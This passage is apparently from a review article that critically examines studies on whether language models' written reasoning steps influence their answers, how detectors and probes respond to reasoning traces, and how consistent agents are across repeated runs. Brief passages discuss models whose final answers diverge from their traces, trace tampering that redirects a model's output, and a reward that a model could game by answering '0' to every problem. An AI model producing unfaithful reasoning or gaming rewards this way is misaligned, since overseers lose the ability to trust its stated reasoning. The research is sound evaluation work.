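Here $\ell_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's raw score for the correct next token and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is its score for the best wrong one. Dividing by $S$, the typical spread of that model's scores, makes different models comparable. The influence of a step is the percentage of this margin that disappears when the step is corrupt:

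$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. A value above 100 means a wrong answer has overtaken the correct one, and a negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The table shows the results for three small non-reasoning models on GSM8K's word problems and PrOntoQA's logic puzzles about invented categories.

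| Model | Average influence, word problems | Average influence, logic puzzles | Most influential step, word problems | Most influential step, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 6 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | 5 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 16 |

On the word problems, one false step removed nearly all the margin for two of the models. On the logic puzzles, Gemma was right 99% of the time, yet corrupting its steps made it more confident. Ye, Wong and colleagues conclude that Gemma already had the answer and that the written steps interfered with it. They may be right, but the corrupted trace is also shorter than the clean one, so Gemma might simply do better with fewer steps. Weak effects are also ambiguous, because if corrupting step 9 changes little, the model may not use step 9, or steps 1 to 8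 may already have been enough. Ye, Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the step without deleting the later ones, although that would again give the model a chance to repair the error.

They also report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then drops, so developers could in theory cut the last steps. The evidence for this range is weak. By the step counts they list, only three of the nine peaks (three models on three tasks) fall inside it, and two are at the last step. The results do suggest that influence is uneven and often greatest fairly late. Von Recum and colleagues found that late errors usually did less harm, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Their models could keep writing after the error, whereas the models here had to answer immediately.

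A trace can also leave out things the model represents internally. In a bracket-matching task, a probe (a simple classifier) could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, even though Gemma got none of the problems right.

### Training a model to use its own steps

Training partly determines how much a model depends on its written steps. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose chess moves. Each trace covers several candidate moves and contains specific claims about each one, such as what it captures, how play would probably continue, and the player's chance of winning. Software can check all these claims against the rules of chess or a strong chess engine's output.

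All the models first learned this format from 10,000 example traces. Some then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final move. Others received what Kim and colleagues call verifiable process supervision, which also rewards the claims:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, and the weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the types the model still gets wrong. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and the credit falls to zero when the difference reaches 10 points. One score depends on whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

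Training that rewarded only the move and training with process supervision both raised the share of positions where the model found the best move from about 21% to about 54%. But when only the move was rewarded, the models became less likely to choose the move they had rated highest in their traces. The share of positions in which they did so fell from 96% to 72% for Qwen3-8B and from 98% to 31% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With process supervision, it stayed at about 98% for both models.

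Some of the fall probably reflects missing claims rather than contradictions. Kim and colleagues scored a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. After training on moves alone, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had an average error of exactly 100 points, so it had apparently stopped giving usable win rates.

They then edited the traces to test how much the final move depended on the written claims. Changing the order of the stated win rates changed the final move in 93.6% of positions after process supervision, compared with 41.5% after training on moves alone. Replacing the move named in the trace's conclusion changed the final move in 83.6% of positions after process supervision and 57.8% after training on moves alone. This is strong evidence that process supervision tied the move to the written analysis, which is unsurprising because it rewarded exactly that. The models trained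 on moves alone also often gave every candidate nearly the same win rate, so there was less for an edit to change.

Results were similar in arithmetic. Qwen3-0.6B solved 76% of GSM8K problems whether it was trained with rewards for the final answer alone or with process supervision. Its final answer matched the conclusion of its trace only 62% of the time with answer-only rewards, compared with 89% with process supervision. With answer-only rewards, 38% of answers didn't match the trace but only 24% were wrong, so at least 14% were right even though the trace reached a different conclusion.

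A model that relies on its written steps can be manipulated through them. Anyone who could alter the win rates in the process-supervised model's trace could redirect its move almost every time. Li and colleagues' adversarial training encourages models to rely less on the trace, because a model could earn its reward by ignoring the corrupted steps. Their models also got better at finding errors, so they were probably not just ignoring the trace. Still, training could raise the recovery rate while making the trace less faithful, and a developer who measures only one of the two would not notice.

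### Which answer does the model favour along the way?

Researchers can also leave a trace unaltered and measure which answer the model favours at each point. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, do this with a method called CoVo. They sample several traces for the same question and collect the different final answers. They then calculate how far each point in a trace is from each answer:

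$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

The state $s_i$ is the question plus the first $i$ steps, so $s_0$ is the question alone. The answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, and its distance from $s_i$ is small if the model would assign it a high probability when forced to answer immediately. The favoured answer at each state is the one with the smallest distance.

CoVo's consistency is the share of a trace's states that favour the answer the trace eventually gives. (This is consistency within one trace, unlike the consistency across runs that other researchers measure.) Volatility is the position of the last state that favours a different answer, divided by the number of states. With $T$ states numbered from 0,

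$$\text{Con} = \frac{\text{number of states that favour the final answer}}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Vol} = \frac{\text{number of the last state that does not}}{T}$$

Suppose a trace has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and only state 2 favours another answer. Its consistency is 4/5 = 0.8 and its volatility is 2/5 = 0.4. If the exception were state 4 instead, consistency would still be 0.8, but volatility would rise to 0.8 because the exception would come at the end of the trace.

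Both measures can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but both were related to whether the model's answer was correct. On competition mathematics and a broad test of academic subjects, correct traces usually moved towards their final answer early and stayed there, while wrong ones fluctuated for longer.

High consistency, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign of more deliberate reasoning, could just as well mean that the model didn't need to reason. A trace can have a consistency of 1 only if the model already favoured the final answer at state 0, before writing anything. A trace for an easy question, with steps that had no effect on the answer, would get the same score as a careful argument for an answer the model had initially guessed correctly.

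CoVo uses these measures as a training reward, so that a model can learn without anyone supplying correct answers. The simplest version subtracts volatility from consistency, which gives 0.4 for the five-state trace, and averages the result over all $G$ traces that share a final answer. To reduce the effect of outliers, Zhang, Yao and colleagues prefer a version that treats each trace as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle:

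$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i) \right\rVert$$

The paper presents this reward as behaving like the simple version, but here volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between traces. If every trace in a group has the same volatility, the arrows point the same way and the reward is the traces' average consistency, however high the volatility is. For the five-state trace on its own, the reward is 0.8.

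Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with CoVo solved 68.2% of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.4% when trained with GRPO, which used the correct answers. A third method, which rewards the most common final answer and ignores the reasoning, reached 67.8%, or two fewer problems than CoVo. Across seven benchmarks and two 3B models, CoVo matched or beat this voting method every time, usually by half a point or less. Some of the gain may come from CoVo's bonus for exploring less likely steps. The trace measures could still help prevent cheating, since a model can earn full reward from a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem.

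### Several routes to one answer

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow all the candidate answers at once. They stop a trace every 16 tokens, sample 16 continuations from that point, and count the final answers. The result is a series of probability distributions, which they describe with four kinds of measure:

- exploration, the effective number of answers still in play;
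- revision, how often the leading answer changes and whether an earlier leader returns;
- motion, how much probability moves between answers;
- commitment, the point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability.

If $p_k(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ at checkpoint $k$, exploration and motion are

$$S_k = \exp\Big(-\sum_a p_k(a)\log p_k(a)\Big) \qquad\qquad J_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)|$$

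In one example question, every continuation ends in either 12 or 18. At five checkpoints, the number ending in 18 is 4, 4, 12, 15 and 15 out of 16. The most common answer changes once, from 12 to 18. Total motion is 0 + 0.5 + 0.19 + 0 = 0.69, and the model commits to 18 at the fourth checkpoint, three quarters of the way through. The effective number of answers is about 1.75 at both the second and third checkpoints, because a 4–12 split is as uncertain as a 12–4 split. A measure of uncertainty alone would therefore miss the switch from 12 to 18.

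If researchers know the correct answer, they can also classify the route to the final one.

| Route | What happened to the correct answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable success | It led throughout | Right |
| Rescue | It was behind at first but led at the end | Right |
| Detour success | It led at first, lost the lead and regained it | Right |
| Fragile success | It was not leading at the end, but the model happened to give it | Right |
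| Never discovered | It never led | Wrong |
| Escape | It led at first but not at the end | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | It took the lead partway through and lost it again | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | It led at the end, but the model happened to give another answer | Wrong |

Across four benchmarks and sixteen open-weight models of up to 34B parameters, models with similar accuracy often had quite different mixtures of these routes. Wrong answers can therefore arise in different ways, which may need different remedies. Stopping earlier could help with an escape, but not when the correct answer was never the leading one.

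On every measure, traces also varied more within a single model and benchmark than between models or benchmarks. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures capture something about individual traces. But they sampled only one trace per question, so the variation could come from some questions being harder than others. Sampling error also adds variation. If two answers are equally likely and nothing changes between checkpoints, two sets of 16 continuations will still differ by 0.14 on average, which counts as motion.

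Combinations of model and benchmark with high accuracy tended to have fewer candidate answers, fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment to one answer. This may mostly reflect that a model that can solve a problem keeps reaching the same answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether their measures can improve error prediction.

These methods could help to separate steps the model repaired from steps it never used, but the choice of method matters. Suppose someone inserts a false step that the model always corrects two sentences later. The 16 continuations would include the correction, so the distribution of answers would hardly change, as it would if the model had never used the step. CoVo's distance instead measures the answer the model would give immediately. If support for the correct answer drops after the false step and returns after "Wait, no", the model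 probably used the step and then repaired it. If support never drops, the model either ignored the step or rejected it at once. Both studies used unaltered traces, so neither tested this.

### Can answers agree while the reasoning varies?

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) credits Liu and colleagues with finding that larger models can give stable answers through an unstable process. An operator who gets the same answer from several runs may therefore be wrong to assume that the reasoning was stable too. To examine this, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu ran seven models three times on each of 975 questions and measured how often the answers agreed and how similar the traces were in meaning.

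Şenol and colleagues' own results seem to contradict their claim, because trace similarity (0.82 to 0.93) was higher than answer agreement (0.49 to 0.78) in all seven models, but the two scales are not comparable. BERTScore, the similarity measure, tends to be high for any two passages on the same subject unless researchers rescale it, which Şenol and colleagues did not do. Two traces about the same word problem could score above 0.9 even if one adds and the other subtracts.

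The agreement figures also have a problem. On a set of yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-70B's answers agreed only 28.7% of the time. At least two of any three yes/no answers must match, so agreement between pairs can't fall below 33.3%. Some replies must have contained no answer the software could extract, so the low score is partly due to formatting. The study therefore can't show whether stable answers hide unstable reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give better evidence that traces with the same final answer can reach it in different ways, although they compared traces from different models. For agents, researchers can compare the actions taken as well as the text.

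Şenol and colleagues also checked whether each sentence in a trace contradicted the one before it. This measure of coherence barely correlated with accuracy (−0.08) across 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was the least accurate of the seven models and had the most coherent traces. One reason is that the measure compares only neighbouring sentences, so it would miss a false total that later sentences use consistently. It also gives any one-sentence reply a perfect score. Fluent, locally coherent reasoning is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

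### What do detectors respond to?

Hallucination detectors try to flag wrong answers without knowing the right ones, and some newer detectors do this by comparing several reasoning traces for the same question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026) tests whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answers. It uses two edits that leave the reasoning unchanged. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the sentences that announce the answer. A trace that originally ended in a wrong answer still counts as wrong after either edit, so a detector that responds to the reasoning should still be able to flag it.

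Many could not, in tests of eight detectors across five models and four benchmarks, with ten traces per question. On Gemma-3-27B's traces from an object-tracking task, the detector RACE had an AUROC of 0.76 after FORCE and 0.55 after REMOVE (0.5 is chance). On graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.24 after FORCE and 0.59 after REMOVE. The 0.24 means that RACE usually rated the wrong cases as more reliable, although it was designed to examine reasoning as well as answers. Another detector, which measures disagreement in meaning, scored exactly 0.50 after FORCE in all twenty combinations of model and benchmark. After REMOVE, it scored up to 0.80 on competition mathematics.

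Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, which measures features such as the number of question marks and hedging words and the length of steps, along with how many words the ten traces share. It doesn't check the logic. After FORCE, it was the best of the eight detectors in 17 of the 20 combinations, with an average score of about 0.67. So the reasoning text contains some information about whether the answer is right, even when the answer is hidden.

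The scores still ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. TRACT was stable across the two edits mainly because it already discards the sentences that announce the answer. The answer may also remain in the reasoning, since the last step often states the result. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the edits as necessary checks and say that passing them doesn't prove a detector verifies the logic.

They also combined TRACT with each of the other detectors and chose the best combination for each model. On ordinary traces, this raised the average score by 5 to 20 points out of 100 over TRACT alone, so the other detectors add something to TRACT. Showing that reading the reasoning improves an answer-based detector would require comparing the combination with that detector alone.

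TRACT also gives all ten traces for a question the same score, so it can't identify which of them went wrong. It may work largely by detecting hard questions, on which models tend to hedge and write at length. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, by He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), shows how much differences in question difficulty can raise a detector's score. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. A detector that could tell only which question a trace answered would score 0.90 on the pooled traces, but 0.50 on the traces for either question alone.

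He et al. tested how well probes on the internal activations of four open-weight models, with 4B to 8B parameters, could separate right traces from wrong ones. They sampled 32 traces for each question and tested the probes first across all questions, then among traces for the same question.

| Benchmark | Average score across questions | Average score within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 0.68 | 0.55 |
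| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the probes' apparent ability to judge reasoning disappeared when the question was held fixed. The one clear exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the word problems, where the score barely changed (0.63 and 0.62), but this model's within-question score on the other two benchmarks was also 0.51. A probe that recognises hard questions can still help an operator decide which answers need checking, but it is of little use for choosing the best of several attempts or detecting that someone has corrupted one.

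The activations may contain more information than these probes found. He and colleagues propose training on pairs of right and wrong traces for the same question, matched by relative position. Matching by step number can mislead, because step 2 might restate the problem in one trace and do the main calculation in another. If most traces have five steps, their method matches the steps of a three-step trace to positions 1, 3 and 5. They report that this ranks traces for the same question better, and that shifting a model's activations in the learned direction can change its answer.

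## How consistent are agents when they repeat a task?

An agent that books the meeting with Dave ten times, from the same starting point each time, may make different tool calls on different runs. Consistency across runs is how similar these trajectories are, whereas CoVo measures consistency within a single reasoning trace. An operator can usually measure consistency across runs without knowing the right answer, so it could help decide which results to trust. Whether it helps depends on what counts as the same behaviour and on whether more consistent agents are also right more often.

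### Outcomes, actions and costs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency. Outcome consistency is high if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a given task. Trajectory consistency compares how often each type of action occurs and, separately, the order of the actions. Resource consistency compares the resources used, such as money, time and the number of calls. The scheme has no separate score for the arguments of a call, such as a search query or a date.

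If a share $p$ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, the task's outcome consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if three agree. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still average 0.2, because its runs would sometimes agree by chance. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this formula after readers spotted a mistake. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), prints a different version, which gives almost the same score to every task with mixed results.

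Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. Every model's outcomes were modestly consistent across runs, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. The agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run, but the order varied more. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

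The researchers set the temperature to zero in every model where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, so the remaining variation in those models came from other sources, such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. Other studies use higher temperatures, so their consistency scores are not directly comparable.

An agent can be consistent without succeeding often. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page for the same project, lists one agent that succeeded 32.1% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another that succeeded 80.8% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.65.

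Models with similar average success can also differ in consistency. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a software cockpit. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same average success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and Gemini on 42.5%. Inability explains only some of the failures. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

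### Comparing tool calls

Yagubyan compares the order of the tools separately from their arguments. Tool sequence similarity uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of tool names that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's list into another's. For runs $a$ and $b$ with $|a|$ and $|b|$ calls,

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

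The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of action order the same way.

Suppose an agent attempts the meeting task three times:

1. search, lookup, schedule
2. search, lookup, schedule
3. search, schedule

Runs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1. Run 3 differs from each of them by one deletion out of three calls, so both pairs score $1 - 1/3 = 0.667$. The average is $(1 + 0.667 + 0.667)/3 = 0.778$.

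Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step number. If $F$ and $F'$ are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, the score for that step is

$$\frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

The number of arguments that match exactly between two calls is divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. Yagubyan averages this ratio over every pair of runs and every step that both runs reach.

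Matching calls by step number understates argument consistency when a run skips a call. Suppose all three runs use identical arguments whenever they make the same call. Run 3 schedules the meeting at step 2, where the other runs look Dave up, so that step scores zero when run 3 is compared with either of them. Runs 1 and 2 match on all three steps, and each of the other pairs matches on one step out of two, so 5 of the 7 comparisons match, or 0.714. Argument consistency is therefore lower than sequence similarity even though the agent never varied an argument. *GraphACM* (2026) proposes comparing actions only where two runs have reached equivalent states, which should avoid this problem.

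The table scores four other runs against run 1, assuming the calendar call has five arguments and the other calls have one each. The "mix of actions" column uses Rabanser and colleagues' frequency measure, which ignores order.

| How the second run differs from run 1 | Mix of actions | Tool sequence | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It words the search query and the meeting title differently | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
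| It invites the wrong Dave but is otherwise identical | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| It skips the lookup | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| It looks Dave up before searching the email | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The run that invites the wrong Dave, a stranger, scores higher on argument consistency than the run that only changes some wording. Argument consistency weights every argument equally, so it doesn't distinguish harmless variations from harmful ones. Inviting the wrong Dave doesn't affect either of the other two measures.

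### Yagubyan's 1,140 runs

In April 2026, Yagubyan tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, making 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

When agents repeated a task, their tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, and their arguments had an average consistency of 0.69. Llama's sequence similarity was 0.71, while the other models ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. The agents' closing messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time, so a test that checked for exact wording would raise frequent false alarms.

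Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52 and sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions would improve consistency more than changing the model. This is plausible for arguments, where the differences between models were not statistically significant. But switching from Llama to any of the other models would have improved sequence similarity more than clearer instructions would. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clear instructions make agents more reliable at operating a computer, but that agents may still choose different plans for a well-specified task.

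The most important claim is that sequence similarity predicts success. Correctness was 90.2% where similarity was high and 61.2% where it was low. These groups are the two halves of the data according to the text, but the top and bottom thirds according to the chart's caption, which gives 77% correctness for the middle third. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

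### How far can these results be trusted?

Sequence similarity and correctness partly measure the same thing. A run counted as correct only if it used every tool the task required, and the meeting task required search, lookup and schedule in that order. An agent that found Dave's address in the email and skipped the lookup would be marked wrong, even if it booked the right meeting. Under Yagubyan's definitions, both scores fall when an agent skips a required tool in some of its runs.

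The correlation between sequence similarity and correctness is also modest, at 0.32, so similarity accounts for about 10% of the variation in correctness. Yagubyan did not control for the difficulty of individual tasks, and harder tasks could explain some of the correlation by making agents both less consistent and less accurate.

The evidence that argument variation is harmless is even weaker. Its correlation with correctness was 0.12, but the reported significance level implies a sample of only about 75 combinations of model and task, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. That range includes values close to the correlation for sequences. The marking also checked only certain key arguments. Many differences were probably harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, but a different argument can also be an error, such as picking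 the wrong Dave.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends checking just those two calls in production. But the tasks are short, with 13 of the 19 needing at most two different tools and none needing more than four. If divergences were spread evenly over a task with three calls, two thirds of them would fall in the first two steps. The finding therefore doesn't show that agents are especially unstable early. Yagubyan also did not test whether the proposed check catches failures.

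### Search agents and difficult questions

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides better evidence on difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The questions require combining facts from several documents, and the agents had three tools (search, retrieve a document, and finish with an answer). Two runs count as the same only if their whole sequences of actions match, so one extra search makes a run count as different just as a completely different plan would.

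On average, the models used between 2.3 (Claude) and 4.2 (Llama) different sequences per question. When a model used at most two, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

Mehta then grouped the questions by how often all four models answered them correctly. Among the easiest 132 questions, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude (−0.5), which answered over 90% of them correctly whether or not it behaved consistently. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Difficulty evidently explains much of the original gap, and a strong relationship remains only for Gemini. The adjustment is rough because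 each model's own answers help determine which questions count as hard.

Making an agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. In a small test with 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the average number of different sequences from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini. This made both perfectly repeatable, but Claude's accuracy stayed at 85% and Gemini's at 75%.

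For an operator, agreement between final answers may be more useful than agreement between actions. For three of the four models, the best predictor of a wrong answer was how much the final answers varied. For Gemini, it was the number of action sequences. These best predictors had AUROC scores of 0.62 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement on actions at the second step scored only 0.49 to 0.60, which weakens the case for Yagubyan's proposal to check the first two calls. The agents' own confidence ratings were close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models that Mehta compared.

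Mehta tried two ways to use this signal. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 2 points or less, because repeated runs of one agent tend to share the same mistakes. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87% to 88% of the time, 6 to 14 points higher than in a single run, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini gained about 1 point with this method. It might still be worthwhile for an operator who can send the remaining questions to a person, although each question costs three times as much to run.

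This filter cannot catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, the models used at most two action sequences and their majority answer was marked wrong. A few of these answers were correct but worded differently from the expected one, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Claude used the fewest action sequences, but 61% of its errors were consistent in this way, compared with 25% of Llama's. More consistent models can therefore give an operator fewer warnings when they are wrong.

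A coding agent can also look consistent because it always submits a fix, whether or not the fix works. In Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which covers 50 software tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in 100% of its runs, which makes it perfectly consistent by that measure, but it solved the problem in only 44%. Gemini submitted a fix in 70% of its runs and solved the problem in 50%.

### Similar behaviour on different tasks

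The studies so far compare runs of the same task. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, ask whether an agent also behaves similarly from one task to the next. They analyse 9,191 runs by six agent systems on software problems, using a measure that takes four steps:

1. Describe each run with 12 numbers, such as its length, how often it hit errors, and what share of its steps edited files.
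2. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the run succeeded.
3. For each run, work out how much each number raised or lowered the prediction, compared with the classifier's average prediction. This gives a list of 12 contributions, $\phi_i$.
4. Compare these lists for every pair of runs by the same system and average the results.

For a system with $k$ runs, the score is

$$\text{BCM} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \frac{\phi_i \cdot \phi_j}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi_j\rVert}$$

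Two runs count as similar if the same features push the prediction in the same direction. The score is 1 if every pair of runs points in exactly the same direction. The table also gives a score that compares only repeated attempts at the same task.

| System | Tasks solved | Similarity across tasks | Similarity within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
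| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.81 | too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Llama agents behaved more similarly when they retried a task than when they moved to another one. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can be reproducible on one task without having a stable strategy across tasks, and that measures based on repeating a task would not detect this. GPT-4o and Llama 405B had very different scores even though they solved about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4o had only 116 runs.

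The size of the gap between systems depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 numbers on a common scale and compared them directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT systems no longer stood apart from the Llama ones. One possible reason is that the formula ignores how large the contributions are. A run with contributions of 0.01 and 0.02 and a run with −0.01 and −0.02 are both very close to average, but the formula scores them as exact opposites. The Llama systems supplied 56% of the runs, so the average that the classifier learned is probably closer to them, and they could score low partly because they are typical.

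The classifier is fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.69. It may also have learned to recognise particular systems, which would make runs by the same system look alike. The three Llama agents used the same surrounding software, which could explain some of their difference from the other agents.

The measure also doesn't capture what the agent was trying to do. An agent can pursue different theories about a bug in two runs that have the same length and number of edits. A low score isn't necessarily bad, since a good programmer should spend more steps searching and testing on some problems than on others.

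### How long does an agent stick to a choice?

An agent may also change its behaviour partway through a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studies this with a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children could have one treat now or a larger reward if they waited. At each of 20 steps, the agent chooses to wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating it earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two.

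They analyse the results with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability that an agent gives in at step $t$, given that it has waited until then. The probability of still waiting after step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

If 6 of 100 agents give in at the first step and 2 of the remaining 94 at the second, the hazard falls from 6% to 2.1%, and $S(2)$ is 0.92. Unlike a single success rate, these figures show when agents fail as well as how many do.

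The study covers eight mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Of 84,525 valid runs, 14,025 (16.6%) ended early. The paper reports 17.6%, perhaps because it averages over the experimental conditions. About 6% of agents gave in at the first step, and the risk was low after that.

This average combines very different models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave in at any point, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 tended to give in early, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had both an early and a late peak. If the models most likely to give in do so first, the remaining runs come increasingly from the other models, and the average hazard falls even if no individual model becomes less likely to give in as its runs continue.

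The agent's assigned role had the largest effect. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by 8.65. Whether this counts as inconsistency is debatable, since an agent playing a child who craves a marshmallow may be following its instructions. Requiring the agent to question itself before each choice increased the odds of giving in by 10%.

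In this study, the same behaviour means continuing to wait, so the measure does not compare repeated runs. An agent that gave in at the first step every time would be perfectly repeatable, but its survival curve would drop to zero immediately. The study also defines waiting as success, so it can't show whether steadiness predicts success at anything else. Its main contribution is the method, which could help with tasks where an agent has to follow a rule for a long time.

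### Training agents to be consistent

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure how far two runs are likely to drift apart, and then train agents to reduce this. They start both runs from the same point $s$ and compare the actions step by step. If $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two runs' actions at step $t$, the divergence is

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\Big]$$

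The difference $d$ between two actions is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.8, so each step counts 20% less than the one before. GPT-4.1 judges the pairs of actions, and a small network learns to estimate $U$ from the conversation so far. The trained network can then score an agent in the middle of a task without running it again.

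This measure can match messages that have the same meaning but different wording, which an exact text comparison can't do. But it compares actions by step number. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, GPT-4.1 counts both steps as contradictions. The total is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$, even if both runs end with the same bookings. In a check of its judgements, GPT-4.1 also labelled 94% of calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictions, so the measure may often penalise harmless variation.

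Abichandani and colleagues prove that if $U$ is below 0.25, at least $1 - 2U$ of the probability for the agent's next action goes to a single group of equivalent actions. At $U = 0.1$, this minimum is 80%. The proof assumes that the judge groups actions correctly. Every average score they report for a trained agent is above 0.25, so we can infer little from this result about the agents they tested.

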